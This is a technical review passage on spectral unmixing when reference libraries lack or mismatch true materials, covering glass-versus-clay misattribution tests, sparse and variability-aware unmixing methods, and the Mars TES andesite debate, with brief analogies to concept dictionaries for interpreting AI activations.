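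Koeppen and Hamilton also restricted the solver to a single class. With only the other glass available, it fit the spectrum of silica-K₂O glass as 100% glass, with an error of 0.035. With only clays available, it fit the same spectrum as 100% clay, with an error of 0.036. The unrestricted fit had the lowest error, 0.023, but was still three-quarters clay. An analyst who chose by fit error would therefore pick the unrestricted fit over the glass-only fit, which was the only one to identify the class correctly.

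### Why a missing clay was replaced by other clays

Changing the weight on a spectrum makes its dips deeper or shallower but can't move them. The main dip of silica-K₂O glass lies between those of the clays and that of pure silica glass. When the spectrum of silica-K₂O glass is missing, the solver can approximate that dip fairly well by combining clays with pure silica glass.

Pure silica glass is at the end of the row, with nothing in the library beyond it, so when it is withheld the solver can only use its nearest neighbour, silica-K₂O glass. That glass is in the right class, but its dip is in the wrong place, so the fit is poor. Most withheld clays had other clays close by. The solver used the most glass for illite, whose main dip has a shoulder that silica-K₂O glass happens to match.

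The library's contents probably contributed too. Removing a clay left six other clays, while removing a glass left only one other glass. If the library had contained a third glass similar to obsidian, that glass might have taken most of the weight that went to saponite and kaolinite. The experiment therefore measures how easily clays replace glass in this library, and the 76% shouldn't be read as a fixed property of the two materials.

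Koeppen and Hamilton had also checked whether the two classes can be separated at all. They used discriminant analysis, which looks for the weighted sum of channels that best divides two groups. On the resulting scale from 0 to 1, the glasses fell at 0.00 and 0.11 and the clays between 0.54 and 1.00. Silica-K₂O glass was much closer to the other glass than to any clay, yet least squares rebuilt it mostly from clays. Discriminant analysis can concentrate on the channels where the groups differ, whereas least squares has to reproduce all of them. (With nine spectra and dozens of channels, some sum that divides the groups will nearly always exist, so the clean separation is weak evidence.)

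Similarly, a probe could accurately detect a concept in activations while a sparse code, built from a dictionary that lacks the concept, assigns its contribution to other concepts.

### From single materials to mixtures

When only the clay was missing from the library, the solver's estimate of the glass share in two-material mixtures was usually within 12 percentage points of the true value. Nontronite caused the largest errors, up to 19 points. When the glass was missing as well, errors reached about 60 points. The solver almost always underestimated the glass share in mixtures with silica-K₂O glass and overestimated it in mixtures with pure silica glass. When pure silica glass made up more than half of the mixture, the solver returned 100% silica-K₂O glass.

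Koeppen and Hamilton summarized these results as a rule. If the right glass is in the library, the estimated glass share is accurate to within ±15% of the combined total of glass and clay. If it isn't, the range widens to ±65%. For a rock with 30% glass and 10% clay, the uncertainty on the glass rises from ±6 to ±26 percentage points. They used these ranges to argue that glass is probably present on Mars.

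The ±65% comes from runs in which both true entries were missing, but withholding the glass alone gave similar results. Both ranges are wide enough to cover every error in the tests, so a typical error is smaller. The ranges also don't show the direction of the error, but an analyst who suspected that an obsidian-like glass was missing would know that the estimate was probably too low.

The mixtures of four materials show that a missing entry can also distort the estimate for a material that is in the library. One set contained 50% silica-K₂O glass, 20% clay, 15% feldspar and 15% pyroxene. When the spectra of that glass and that clay were withheld, the average fit reported 64% clay and only about 2% pyroxene, although the exact pyroxene spectrum was available. Koeppen and Hamilton treat this as a secondary effect because most of the misattribution is between glass and clay. That fairly describes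 the totals, but a reader of this fit would probably conclude that the rock contains no pyroxene.

Missing channels made the confusion slightly worse. Carbon dioxide in the Martian atmosphere hides part of the spectrum from an orbiting instrument, and analysts usually cut that part out. Five of the seven clays have a dip there that neither glass has. Narrowing the cut to keep this dip improved the estimates by about 4 points.

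### When the fit error gave a warning

The fit errors for some of the two-material mixtures show how the warning depends on the amount of missing material.

| Mixture | Fit error, clay withheld | Fit error, clay and glass withheld |
|---|---|---|
| 20% silica-K₂O glass, 80% nontronite | 0.0076 | 0.0086 |
| 50% silica-K₂O glass, 50% nontronite | 0.0046 | 0.0120 |
| 80% silica-K₂O glass, 20% nontronite | 0.0019 | 0.0180 |
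| 20% pure silica glass, 80% Fe-smectite | 0.0040 | 0.0101 |
| 50% pure silica glass, 50% Fe-smectite | 0.0025 | 0.0238 |
| 80% pure silica glass, 20% Fe-smectite | 0.0010 | 0.0403 |

In the last row, removing the glass raised the error fortyfold, which nobody would miss. In the first row it rose by only 13%.

When one missing material dominates the misfit, the error is close to that material's share times its error in the single-spectrum test. For 80% silica-K₂O glass this gives 0.8 × 0.023, or 0.018, which matches the table. By the same calculation, a 5% share of the glass would add only about 0.001 to the error, but the solver would still assign most of that 5% to clays. So as the missing material's share shrinks, the error becomes a weaker sign that something is missing, but the solver still misassigns roughly the same proportion of the material.

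An analyst in the field also has only one of the two columns. Koeppen and Hamilton point out that fit errors are useful for comparing different fits to one spectrum but not for comparing different spectra, because the error depends on how deep the spectrum's dips are. An error of 0.0086 therefore means little by itself. They also note that a difference between two fits matters only if it exceeds the noise, which their study did not examine.

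They learned more from looking at where a fit failed. When the glass was missing, the misfit was concentrated in two parts of the spectrum, at the edges of the dips, and was easy to see on a plot even when the overall error seemed small. When they forced the solver to build either glass from clays alone, it used almost only illite, and the fits were visibly poor.

### Adding irrelevant materials to a real image

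Cerra and colleagues ran the opposite test on DLR's airborne image. They kept all six correct spectra (grass and the five patch materials) and added 12 from elsewhere in the scene, including asphalt, trees, stressed grass, other metal, and pixels that partly covered a white reference panel. Because no correct spectrum was missing, the test isolates the harm done by irrelevant entries. The spectra also came from the image itself, which keeps the mismatch between library and image small.

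The team then limited the number of entries per pixel. For a limit of six, they tried all 18,564 possible sets and kept the one with the smallest residual. Every fit used fully constrained least squares. The table gives the error in the estimated area of the patches, as a percentage of their true area.

| Entries allowed | 3 m patches | 2 m | 1 m | 0.5 m | 0.25 m | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
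| 1 | 4.98% | 11.29% | 40.99% | 98.04% | 100% | 51.06% |
| 2 | 4.96% | 6.84% | 14.25% | 28.77% | 100% | 31.03% |
| 4 | 3.19% | 6.27% | 11.18% | 10.32% | 81.63% | 22.52% |
| 6 | 4.30% | 6.80% | 14.61% | 16.35% | 37.17% | 15.85% |
| No limit | 3.92% | 6.68% | 13.65% | 17.59% | 59.41% | 20.25% |

The drop in the mean from 20.25% to 15.85% comes entirely from the smallest patches, so it doesn't show that sparsity helps in general. For the three largest sizes, the limit of six made the results slightly worse. A 0.25 m patch covers 0.0625 square metres, about an eighth of a pixel, so the improvement on it is roughly 0.014 square metres, or 3% of a pixel. There are only five such patches, one for each material. Cerra and colleagues describe the results as promising but less clear than those on synthetic data, which seems right.

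There is much stronger evidence that too tight a limit does damage, and the amount depends on patch size. With one entry per pixel, the 3 m patches were still accurate to about 5%, because most of their pixels contain a single material, but the error for the 0.5 m patches was 98%. An explanation restricted to very few concepts would have the same weakness, because it could identify the dominant concept well but miss those that contribute a small share.

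The test also shows that a good fit to the measured light doesn't guarantee accurate areas. The unrestricted fit could use any combination allowed under the limit, so it matched the light at least as closely, but its areas were worse.

Even with the six correct spectra, the solver confused some materials when Cerra and colleagues added strong noise to the image. It mixed up grass with green fabric, which also becomes brighter in the near infrared. They suspect that it also used bitumen, whose spectrum is almost flat, to match overall brightness and compensate for noise. The white reference panel near the 1 m patches was missing from the six-spectrum library, and several solvers identified it as a large amount of bitumen because both spectra are flat. Cerra and colleagues masked out such areas before their own tests.

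The team acknowledges that its measure of success can miss some errors. It checks the total for each patch rather than each pixel, so an overestimate in one pixel can cancel an underestimate in another. It also reflects weight given to asphalt or trees only if that weight reduces the area estimated for the patch. The team found no significant abundance in the wrong places on the maps of the large patches. The smallest patches cover only about four pixels each, which leaves less room for such errors.

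The checkerboard mixtures in *A benchmark linear unmixing dataset with spectral variability and ground truth* avoid this problem because their proportions are known. But their endmembers are colours printed on paper, so they lack some of the variety of DLR's field.

### Libraries with hundreds of similar entries

Twelve extra spectra are few compared with a mineral library or a list of 15,000 words. Bioucas-Dias and colleagues tested a larger case in the simulations described earlier, with 342 mineral spectra in a well-separated group and in a group of very similar spectra. They generated 1,000 mixtures for each number of materials, with shares drawn at random.

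To count wrong selections in a mixture of, say, five materials, they took the five largest weights in the answer and counted how many belonged to materials that were not in the mixture. Without noise there were no wrong selections, however similar the spectra were. The limit given earlier, about eight materials in moderate noise, is based on this measure.

This count overstates the method's accuracy in two ways. It uses the true number of materials, which an analyst wouldn't know, and it ignores any weight below the cut-off. A fit that gave the right five materials the largest weights and 20 false ones smaller weights would get a perfect score. The team also tuned the penalty by hand to get the best performance, which they could do only because they knew the answer. For the similar spectra in noise, a fairly strong penalty worked best.

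So in a complete library, similar entries led to wrong selections only when there was noise. Koeppen and Hamilton added no noise to their mixtures, and the solver still assigned most of the silica-K₂O glass to clay. A cleaner measurement makes it easier to choose among the entries a library has and to distinguish the residual from noise, but it does not reduce the weight wrongly assigned to other entries when the right one is missing.

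## Simulations and image tests: when the true component varies from its library entry

Koeppen and Hamilton mixed exact copies of library spectra. In a real scene, a library can have an entry for every material and still match none of them exactly. Borsoi, Imbiriba and colleagues (2020) review the many methods for handling this in *Spectral Variability in Hyperspectral Data Unmixing*. Most of these methods let the endmembers change somewhat during the fit. The more an endmember can change, the less certain we can be that it still represents the material it is named after.

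### Why one material has many spectra

The simplest variation is a change in brightness. A slope that faces away from the sun receives less light, which dims all bands by roughly the same factor. Borsoi and colleagues compared 30 red-roof pixels from an image of Pavia with scaled copies of their average spectrum and found an average correlation of 0.993. Non-negative least squares can account for this scaling by adjusting the weights, as it did for the lightly shaded grass and metal. Deep shade is harder to correct because most of its light comes from the sky and is bluer than sunlight.

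Other causes, such as soil moisture or a mineral's grain size and impurities, change the shape of the spectrum, usually by affecting some wavelengths more than others. The US Geological Survey library contains several spectra each of alunite, muscovite and pyrite, and the differences among the pyrite samples follow no common pattern.

Measurement also introduces errors. Before comparing an image with a library, analysts must remove the effect of the atmosphere, which requires estimating its haze and water vapour. In one study that Borsoi and colleagues cite, the corrected spectra were still wrong by up to 15%. In another, uncertainty about haze and vapour worsened abundance estimates by up to 30%. Calibration errors in the library add to the mismatch.

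Because of this mismatch, analysts who use one fixed spectrum per material tend to find too many materials in a pixel and get their proportions wrong.

### Several spectra for each material

Multiple Endmember Spectral Mixture Analysis (MESMA) stores a set of spectra for each material, for example dry, moist and shaded soil. For every pixel, it takes one spectrum from each set, fits the abundances, and repeats this with every other combination. It keeps the combination with the smallest error:

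minimise ‖y − Ma‖² over all allowed M, and over all a ≥ 0 whose entries sum to one

The columns of M are the chosen spectra, one per material, and the vector a holds their abundances. Each spectrum keeps its material's label, whichever variant is chosen.

The number of fits is the product of the set sizes. Three materials with five spectra each need 125 fits per pixel, while six materials with 20 spectra each need 64 million. With larger sets, different combinations are also more likely to explain the pixel almost equally well. Some versions therefore report the minimum, maximum and average abundance over many combinations to show how much the answer depends on the choice of spectra.

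Sparse unmixing is an alternative that needs less computation. It puts all the variants into one dictionary and solves for their weights together. If it picks several variants of the same material, the analyst can add up their weights. A concept dictionary could likewise hold several vectors for "dog", although some concepts in AI models vary along curved surfaces that a few fixed vectors would cover only roughly.

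### A bounded correction for each atom

In *Semiblind Hyperspectral Unmixing in the Presence of Spectral Library Mismatches*, Fu, Ma and two co-authors keep one atom per entry but let it move a short distance. Their method is called DANSER, for "dictionary-adjusted nonconvex sparsity-encouraging regression". It solves

minimise ½‖Y − D′C‖² + λ Σₖ ‖cᵏ‖ᵖ, with ‖d′ₖ − dₖ‖ ≤ ε and C ≥ 0

Y contains all the pixels, one per column. D′ is the corrected library, in which each atom d′ₖ must stay within distance ε of the original dₖ. Row cᵏ of C holds the weights of atom k across the whole image, so the penalty removes an atom from every pixel or from none. Fu and colleagues set p to 0.5, which favours using few atoms more strongly than the lasso's penalty does.

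The algorithm starts from an uncorrected method's answer, then alternates between updating the weights with the atoms held fixed and shifting the atoms to reduce the error. If an atom moves further than ε, the algorithm pulls it back to the edge of its allowed region. The problem has many local solutions, and the team proves only that the algorithm approaches a stationary point, which may not be the best one.

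DANSER applies a single correction to each atom across the whole image, whereas MESMA selects library entries separately for each pixel. DANSER is therefore better suited to an error that affects the whole image, such as poor calibration, than to soil that is wet in one corner and dry in another.

### How pruning discards true materials

DANSER is slow with a large library, so Fu and colleagues first remove entries that are unlikely to be in the scene. The usual tool for this is MUSIC (multiple signal classification), a method from radar and sonar-style array processing. If an image contains N materials and no noise, all its pixels lie in the N-dimensional subspace that the true spectra span. MUSIC estimates this subspace from the pixels and computes, for each library entry, the share of its energy that lies outside:

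γ(k) = ‖P⊥dₖ‖² / ‖dₖ‖²

Here P⊥ removes the part of a vector that lies inside the subspace. If the library is exact and its spectra are different enough, γ is zero for the materials in the scene and positive for all others. The analyst keeps the entries with the smallest γ.

When a true entry doesn't exactly match the component in the image, it no longer lies in the subspace, and an irrelevant entry may be closer to it. The risk is greatest for dark materials because their vectors are short, and an error of a given size turns a short vector further than a long one. Suppose the entry for a dark material has length 1 and an error of length 0.1, which puts it 5.7 degrees outside the subspace. An irrelevant bright entry of length 4 that is 4 degrees outside will rank ahead of it. If MUSIC then discards the dark entry, a small mismatch has left the library without a true component, and no later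 correction can restore it.

The robust version moves each entry by up to ε towards the subspace before computing γ. This turns the entry by at most the angle whose sine is ε/‖dₖ‖, so dark entries can turn further than bright ones. With ε = 0.08, the dark entry in the example ends up about 1 degree from the subspace and the bright one about 3 degrees, which puts them in the right order. Fu and colleagues show that each entry's calculation reduces to a search over one variable, so it remains fast.

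### Results on simulated images

The team drew the true materials at random from 332 mineral spectra and mixed them into images of 5,000 pixels. They then gave the solver a copy of the library with random errors in every spectrum. The largest error ranged from 1% to about 18% of the length of the library's shortest spectrum. Pixel noise was usually low, at about 0.03% of the signal's energy.

In one example with six materials and errors of up to 10%, ordinary MUSIC could not separate two of the true entries from irrelevant ones, but the robust version could. A second test used eight materials and ran 1,000 trials at each error level. Ordinary MUSIC often lost a true material even when the errors were small. The robust version was more likely to retain all eight with only 20 entries kept than ordinary MUSIC was with 60.

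The limit on how far an entry may move also matters. The team tried limits of about 3%, 8% and 14% of the shortest spectrum's length. The loosest worked very well when the library errors were large, but slightly worse than the tighter ones when the errors were small, because it let similar entries all move close to the subspace. The team recommends a conservative limit.

Robust pruning followed by DANSER gave the most accurate abundances at every error level. Robust pruning also improved the uncorrected method, so part of the gain came from keeping the right entries. DANSER took about 16 seconds at the largest errors, compared with about one second for the uncorrected method.

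These tests probably understate the difficulty of real variation. The errors were independent across bands, so they rarely made one mineral look more like another. A change in grain size alters the spectrum smoothly and can make it look more like that of a different mineral.

### The Cuprite scene

Fu and colleagues also tested robust MUSIC on a 1997 airborne spectrometer image of Cuprite, a well-studied mining district in Nevada. Earlier work had found calibration mismatches between this image and the Geological Survey library. Robust MUSIC divided the 332 library entries into two clear groups. The group closer to the image's subspace contained 79 entries, including the four minerals the team was looking for: alunite, buddingtonite, chalcedony and montmorillonite.

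From these 79 entries, DANSER selected 15, while the uncorrected method selected 19. A separate algorithm that estimates the number of materials from the image alone gave 16. DANSER's count is closer to this estimate, but that is weak evidence for the corrections because DANSER also uses a stronger sparsity penalty, which the team credits for the shorter list. DANSER could also have selected about the right number of minerals but the wrong ones.

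The maps give only a rough check. Nobody has measured the true abundances at Cuprite, so the team compared the maps by eye with a classification based on a 1995 image. The two methods produced similar maps for alunite and buddingtonite, but DANSER found more montmorillonite and stronger chalcedony.

### Endmembers built from mixtures of library entries

A different approach assumes that the library surrounds the true spectra even if it contains none of them exactly. Rasti, Zouaoui and colleagues (2023), in *SUnAA*, build each endmember as a weighted average of library entries and solve

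minimise ‖Y − DBA‖²

D is the fixed library. Each column of B holds the weights that combine library entries into one endmember. These weights are non-negative and sum to one, and the columns of DB are the resulting endmembers. Each column of A holds the endmembers' abundances in one pixel, which also sum to one. The algorithm starts with equal weights in B, then alternates between fitting A with B fixed and fitting B with A fixed.

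SUnAA stands for "sparse unmixing using archetypal analysis". Ordinary archetypal analysis builds the endmembers from the image's own pixels, which fails when every pixel is a mixture. SUnAA builds them from library spectra, which can be purer than any pixel. But because the recipe weights must sum to one, it can dim an entry only by mixing in a darker one.

Later methods change the constraints on B or how they solve for it. *Fast Semi-supervised Unmixing using Non-convex Optimization* (Rasti, Zouaoui and colleagues, 2024) introduces two methods, FaSUn and SUnS. FaSUn solves SUnAA's problem faster on a graphics processor. SUnS replaces the sum-to-one condition on the recipes with a penalty λ‖B‖₁ that favours recipes with few ingredients. FaSUn was usually more accurate than SUnS, which failed to recover the map of one material in a simulated image with nine materials and strong noise.

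*MiSiSUn* (Rasti, Koirala and Scheunders, 2026), the most recent version, deals with an ambiguity in images without pure pixels. Mixtures of three materials lie inside a triangle whose corners are the pure spectra (endmembers). If no pixels lie near the corners, a larger triangle fits the data just as well. MiSiSUn adds the penalty λ‖DB − m1ᵀ‖², where m is the image's average spectrum and 1ᵀ is a row of ones that repeats it for each endmember. The penalty favours a tight triangle by pulling the corners towards the average.

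This family of methods performed much better than the alternatives in simulations. On a difficult image with six materials, SUnAA's error was 29% of the size of the true abundances, against 43% for the next-best method. In its own tests, MiSiSUn reduced the error by roughly a further 11% to 30%. But the true spectra in these images came from the same Geological Survey library that the solver used, so the tests measured how well the methods handle heavily mixed pixels more than how well they correct a mismatch. The newer methods also received the true number of materials, which Rasti and colleagues acknowledge is a clear benefit.

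For a real image, the analyst has to choose the number of endmembers. The three studies used the same 250 × 191-pixel part of Cuprite but set the number to 16, 14 and 12. If the number is too low, the method has to merge some materials into one endmember.

### A close spectrum and a good map are different things

Rasti, Koirala and Scheunders also measured the angle between each estimated endmember at Cuprite and the library entry for the mineral it was meant to represent.

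| Mineral | SUnAA | FaSUn | SUnS | MiSiSUn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alunite | 7.7° | 1.5° | 3.7° | 6.0° |
| Chalcedony | 6.1° | 3.4° | 3.1° | 7.3° |
| Kaolinite | 2.5° | 2.7° | 16.6° | 2.8° |
| Montmorillonite | 4.8° | 6.6° | 3.9° | 6.5° |
| Sphene | 8.3° | 16.2° | 10.9° | 3.5° |

FaSUn's alunite spectrum was the closest to the library's, while those of SUnAA and MiSiSUn were four to five times further away. But FaSUn's alunite map matched the geological reference less well than theirs did. The team suggests that the library's alunite may differ from the alunite at Cuprite. If so, a larger angle from the library spectrum could be a correct adjustment.

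A large angle between an estimated endmember and its library entry could also mean that the endmember represents something else. For one of its simulations, the SUnAA paper thinned the Geological Survey library until all spectra were at least 4.4 degrees apart, and 11 of the 20 angles in the table are larger than that. An estimated "montmorillonite" that is 6.5 degrees from its library entry may therefore be closer to another mineral. The MiSiSUn paper warns that endmembers built in this way may not correspond to real ones.

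The way researchers name estimated spectra can hide this problem. To evaluate its method, *Diffusion Posterior Sampler for Hyperspectral Unmixing with Spectral Variability Modeling* (2025) matches estimated endmembers to reference spectra by the angle between them. This is reasonable when the list of materials is complete, but if a material is missing, the same procedure can give its spectrum the name of the nearest listed material.

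### A better fit can come with worse abundances

Borsoi and colleagues compared several remedies on a simulated image of vegetation, soil and water, where they knew the true abundances. They used a physical model of leaves to generate the vegetation spectra and varied the light on the soil and water. The table gives each method's errors as a percentage of those from fully constrained least squares with one fixed spectrum per material.

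| Method | How it handles variation | Error in abundances | Error in reproducing the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse unmixing with a fractional penalty | Several spectra per material | 61% | 67% |
| MESMA | Several spectra per material | 61% | 67% |
| DeepGUn | A neural network learns how spectra vary | 73% | 136% |
| BCM | A probability distribution for each material | 82% | 197% |
| ELMM | A brightness factor for each material in each pixel | 88% | 53% |
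| RUSAL | A general allowance for modelling errors | 96% | 45% |

RUSAL reproduced the image best but barely improved the abundance estimates. BCM reproduced the image only half as well as the simple baseline but estimated the abundances more accurately. A flexible model can match the light by changing the spectra, the abundances or both, and the size of the residual doesn't show whether it made the right change.

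The two methods that chose from stored spectra did best. Borsoi and colleagues think this is because the spectra came from the image itself, which contained many pure pixels. A laboratory library would probably have helped less. Borsoi and colleagues also tuned several of the methods on a similar image with known abundances, and they describe the comparison as an illustration rather than a full evaluation.

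### How a correction can hide a missing material

DANSER assumes that every material in the scene has a library entry, even if it is inaccurate, so the method addresses inaccurate entries but not missing ones. If a material has no entry, the same adjustments that correct an inaccurate spectrum can turn another material's spectrum into that of the missing material.

Suppose the scene contains an unlisted mineral whose spectrum is 7 degrees from the shortest spectrum in the library. With a fixed library, fitting that one entry leaves 1.5% of the mineral's energy in the residual. If the entry can move by up to 8% of its length, it can turn by almost 5 degrees, and the energy left in the residual falls to about 0.2%. With a limit of 14%, the entry can match the mineral exactly. The fit then recovers the correct spectrum under the wrong mineral's name, and the residual no longer shows that the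 library lacks the mineral.

DANSER has some protection against this because it applies only one correction to each atom for the whole image. If the scene also contains the material that the entry stands for, one corrected atom can't match both materials. Methods that adjust the spectra separately in every pixel lack this protection. One model in the review by Borsoi and colleagues gives each material its own scaling factor in every band of every pixel. In the earlier three-band example, it could turn grass into red metal by halving the green value and multiplying the red by 8 and the near-infrared by 1.2. Only training data or additional penalties can rule out such a change.

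Additive corrections, such as those in *Hyperspectral Unmixing using a Structured Linear Mixing Model with Additive Spectral Variability* (2026), need similar limits. In *Spectral Variability Augmented Sparse Unmixing of Hyperspectral Images* (2021), Zhang, Mei and colleagues put the variation in a separate library. They take spectra from the image, assign the main patterns to the materials and the minor ones to variability, and fit each pixel with both. This keeps the named spectra fixed. But if a missing material resembles one of the variability patterns, the fit can treat it as variability, leaving it unnamed and removing it from the residual.

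A safer limit would allow only changes the material can undergo. The leaf model that Borsoi and colleagues used, PROSPECT-D, computes a spectrum from quantities such as chlorophyll, water and dry matter. It can produce many different leaves, but it has no parameter for red paint. Such models exist for only some materials, and fitting their parameters along with the abundances is difficult.

An analyst can also check the recipes in SUnAA and its successors, which list the library entries that make up each endmember. A recipe that combines several alunite spectra probably corrects for variation, while one that combines unrelated minerals may stand for a material that the library lacks. If the silica-K₂O glass were removed from Koeppen and Hamilton's library and SUnAA had to reproduce it, SUnAA would probably build a single endmember mostly from saponite and kaolinite, and an analyst who looked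 only at the largest ingredient would mistake the glass for clay.

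## Field observation: competing readings of one spectrum from Mars

In the controlled tests, researchers knew what a signal contained or could measure it on the ground. Geologists who study Mars from orbit usually can't check their readings this way. To map the planet's minerals globally, they relied on the Thermal Emission Spectrometer (TES), an infrared instrument on NASA's Mars Global Surveyor, which reached Mars in 1997. They disagreed for years about one averaged TES spectrum, largely because one library of reference spectra included a type of glass that another left out.

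In *A global view of Martian surface compositions from MGS-TES* (2000), Bandfield, Hamilton and Christensen described two spectra that account for most of the planet's dark, relatively dust-free ground. Surface Type 1 is most common in the old southern highlands, and Surface Type 2 in the younger northern plains. They interpreted Type 1 as basalt and Type 2 as andesite or something close to it. Andesite is a volcanic rock with more silica than basalt. On Earth, it forms mostly where one plate sinks beneath another and releases water that helps the mantle melt. There is no evidence that this happened on Mars, so a huge plain of andesite would be hard to explain.

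### Three libraries and two kinds of rock

Bandfield's team used 45 spectra of igneous, sedimentary and metamorphic minerals. In 2001, Hamilton, Wyatt and colleagues fitted the same two Martian spectra with 29 library entries chosen for volcanic rocks (*Analysis of terrestrial and Martian volcanic compositions using thermal emission spectroscopy*). They also concluded that Type 2 was andesite.

A year later, two of that paper's co-authors, Wyatt and McSween, offered another interpretation in *Spectral evidence for weathered basalt as an alternative to andesite*. They used 39 entries chosen to represent fresh basalt and basalt altered by water at low temperature. They left out high-silica glass, and the fit used clays in its place.

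| | Bandfield's team | Hamilton and colleagues | Wyatt and McSween |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library entries | 45 | 29 | 39 |
| Fit error, Type 1 | 0.0018 | 0.0026 | 0.0018 |
| Fit error, Type 2 | 0.0009 | 0.0023 | 0.0014 |
| Feldspar in Type 2 | 35% | 49% | Mostly plagioclase, with about 15% potassium feldspar |
| Pyroxene in Type 2 | 10% | 8% | Low |
| High-silica glass in Type 2 | 25% | 28% | Not in the library |
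| Clays and other sheet silicates in Type 2 | 15% | 8% | About 30% |
| Interpretation of Type 2 | Andesite | Andesite | Weathered basalt |

TES can't reliably detect amounts below about 10–15%, so the first two fits don't establish that Type 2 contains any pyroxene or clay.

The fit errors can't settle the dispute. The largest library gave the lowest error for Type 2, but that fit used 12 entries, while the fit by Hamilton and colleagues used seven. Hamilton and colleagues point out that extra entries in very small amounts often only compensate for slight mismatches. The clay-based fit also had a lower error than their glass-based one. Wyatt and McSween considered all three sets of minerals equally valid descriptions of the spectrum.

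Hamilton and colleagues had argued that because their fit was good, their library was missing no major component. By the same argument, Wyatt and McSween's library would be complete without high-silica glass, but a good fit can't support both conclusions.

### Why clays could replace the glass

The glass that Wyatt and McSween left out has the same composition as the silica-K₂O glass in the later withholding experiment, where the solver rebuilt it mostly from clays. In their fit to the Martian spectrum, an iron-rich smectite and a calcium montmorillonite replaced the glass. The dip that distinguishes both clays from the glass is at about 18 to 20 micrometres, almost entirely within the range (roughly 12 to 20 micrometres) that analysts exclude because of carbon dioxide in the Martian atmosphere.

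Wyatt and McSween omitted the glass because fresh basalt rarely contains much of it, and the glass usually weathers to clay. This is sensible if the rock is basalt, but fitting the spectrum with a library that assumes basalt can't test that assumption. Their fit showed that weathered basalt was compatible with the spectrum, but it did not rule out andesite.

The volcanic library had the opposite limitation. Hamilton and colleagues had checked their method on 32 volcanic rocks from Earth but had not studied how large amounts of weathering products would affect the results. They also assumed any glass in the fit was volcanic, and acknowledged that they would need new criteria if weathering could produce a similar glass.

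Wyatt and McSween tried all three libraries on a piece of lava from the Columbia River region of the United States. All three fits to a freshly cut face gave mostly plagioclase and pyroxene. The fits to the naturally weathered face disagreed as they had on Mars. The first two libraries gave substantial high-silica glass, while the third gave alteration minerals and less pyroxene. The fit errors for the weathered face were 0.0023, 0.0034 and 0.0030.

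This time they could check the answer under a microscope, which showed that the rock contained plagioclase, pyroxene, high-silica glass and clays. The fit from the 45-entry library agreed best with this. However, that fit gave more glass on the weathered face than on the fresh one, although weathering destroys volcanic glass. Wyatt and McSween suggested that some of the "glass" was amorphous silica, a weathering product with a similar spectrum. The disputed component on Mars could also be amorphous silica, rather than volcanic glass or clay.

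### When agreement between libraries helps

For Type 1, all three libraries gave large amounts of plagioclase and pyroxene and few weathering products. Wyatt and McSween took this agreement as evidence that the minerals were correct. Comparing libraries is a useful check because an identification that depends on one questionable entry should change when that entry is removed. The comparison also distinguished the two surfaces, which the fit error did not, since the 45-entry library fitted the disputed Type 2 spectrum with half the error of the undisputed Type 1 spectrum. Errors for different spectra are not strictly comparable, however.

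But the value of agreement depends on how the libraries differ. The first two also gave the same result for Type 2, but both contained high-silica glass. The third library showed how much the andesite interpretation depended on that entry.

Agreement between methods is also weaker evidence when the methods share an input. Hamilton and colleagues classified the rock using four schemes, and Type 2 came out as andesite in three of them. Two of those three used the minerals from the same fit, so any mistake about the glass would have affected both. The third compared the spectrum directly with spectra of rocks from Earth. This avoided the fit, but a weathered basalt could still look like andesite.

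Researchers could apply the same check to a concept dictionary by explaining one activation with several dictionaries. Two word lists drawn from the same collection of captions would probably lack many of the same concepts, so their agreement would be weak evidence for the explanation. Researchers would learn more by removing the most heavily weighted concept and checking whether a different explanation fits almost as well.

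### How much glass could there be?

Koeppen and Hamilton applied the error ranges from their withholding experiment to the result from the 45-entry library. That fit contained about 25% glass and 12% clay, or 37% in total. If the library's glass resembles the glass on Mars, their ±15% rule, applied to that total, gives an uncertainty of about 6 percentage points, so the surface contains 19% to 31% glass. If the library has the wrong glass and the wrong clays, the ±65% rule widens the range to 1% to 49%.

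They concluded that glass is a likely component of the surface. The narrower range supports this conclusion, because even its lower end is above the detection limit, but the wider range does not. They preferred the narrower range because the fit included both glass and clay, which they took as a sign that both might be present. This is a weak reason, since their solver had also returned a mixture of glass and clay for silica-K₂O glass alone.

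Their case against pure silica glass is stronger. In their tests, leaving this glass out of the library produced large and distinctive misfits, which the fits to Mars don't show. They also cite fits by other researchers in which pure silica glass was available but not used.

Koeppen and Hamilton wrote that either volcanic glass or a weathering product could explain the glass-like component, if its spectrum resembled that of silica-K₂O glass. Their calculation therefore made it less likely that the component was all clay, but didn't show that the northern plains were andesite.

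### What the location suggested

A map of Type 2 shows where the spectrum occurs, regardless of which minerals produce it. In 2002, Wyatt and McSween noted that nearly all the Type 2 material in the north lies within the proposed shoreline of an ancient ocean. They suggested that basalt had weathered under the water, or that weathered sediment had collected there.

In *Global geologic context for rock types and surface alteration on Mars*, Wyatt, McSween and colleagues (2004) compared the map with newer measurements of ice and crustal thickness. Type 2 was most abundant at latitudes above about 30 degrees in both hemispheres, where ice-rich deposits occur. A northern ocean could not explain the Type 2 material in the south, so they proposed that contact with ice had lightly weathered the basalt, perhaps with help from temporary bodies of water in the north.

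The map also fitted poorly with andesite. On Earth, andesite is mostly associated with thick continental crust, but the largest area of Type 2 lies over thin crust. If the andesite had formed from basaltic magma, the two rocks should be similar in age, but the northern material is much younger than the southern basalt.

Wyatt and colleagues also pointed out that no Martian meteorite of a suitable age is andesitic. This is weaker evidence, because Hamilton and colleagues had noted that the 14 meteorites known in 2001 might have come from as few as three impacts.

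The location is difficult to explain with planet-wide volcanism, but it doesn't show what the disputed component is. The match with ice is also imperfect. In the north, Type 1 changes to Type 2 at about 20 degrees latitude, which does not line up well with the edge of the ice-rich deposits. Wyatt and colleagues also allow that some andesite could have formed locally.

### Laboratory samples of altered rock

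One proposal was that oxidised basalt similar to Martian meteorites could produce both surface spectra. Michelle Minitti and two co-workers made synthetic basalts and baked them in air at 700°C for a week. The baked basalts' reflectance spectra, converted to emission spectra, looked like those from Mars.

Hamilton and Minitti (2003), in *Are oxidized shergottite-like basalts an alternative to "andesite" on Mars?*, then measured the emission of two of these samples directly and found the resemblance poor. Fitting the spectra with the 45-entry library gave 40% and 50% sheet silicates, which were almost certainly spurious because the samples were baked igneous rocks. The fit errors were two to three times those for the corresponding Martian spectra, and the misfits were easy to see.

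Hamilton and Minitti reasonably concluded that the library lacked something in the samples. They also took the better fits to the Mars data as evidence that the library contained all the major components on Mars. That doesn't follow, because a missing component may barely raise the error when other entries resemble it.

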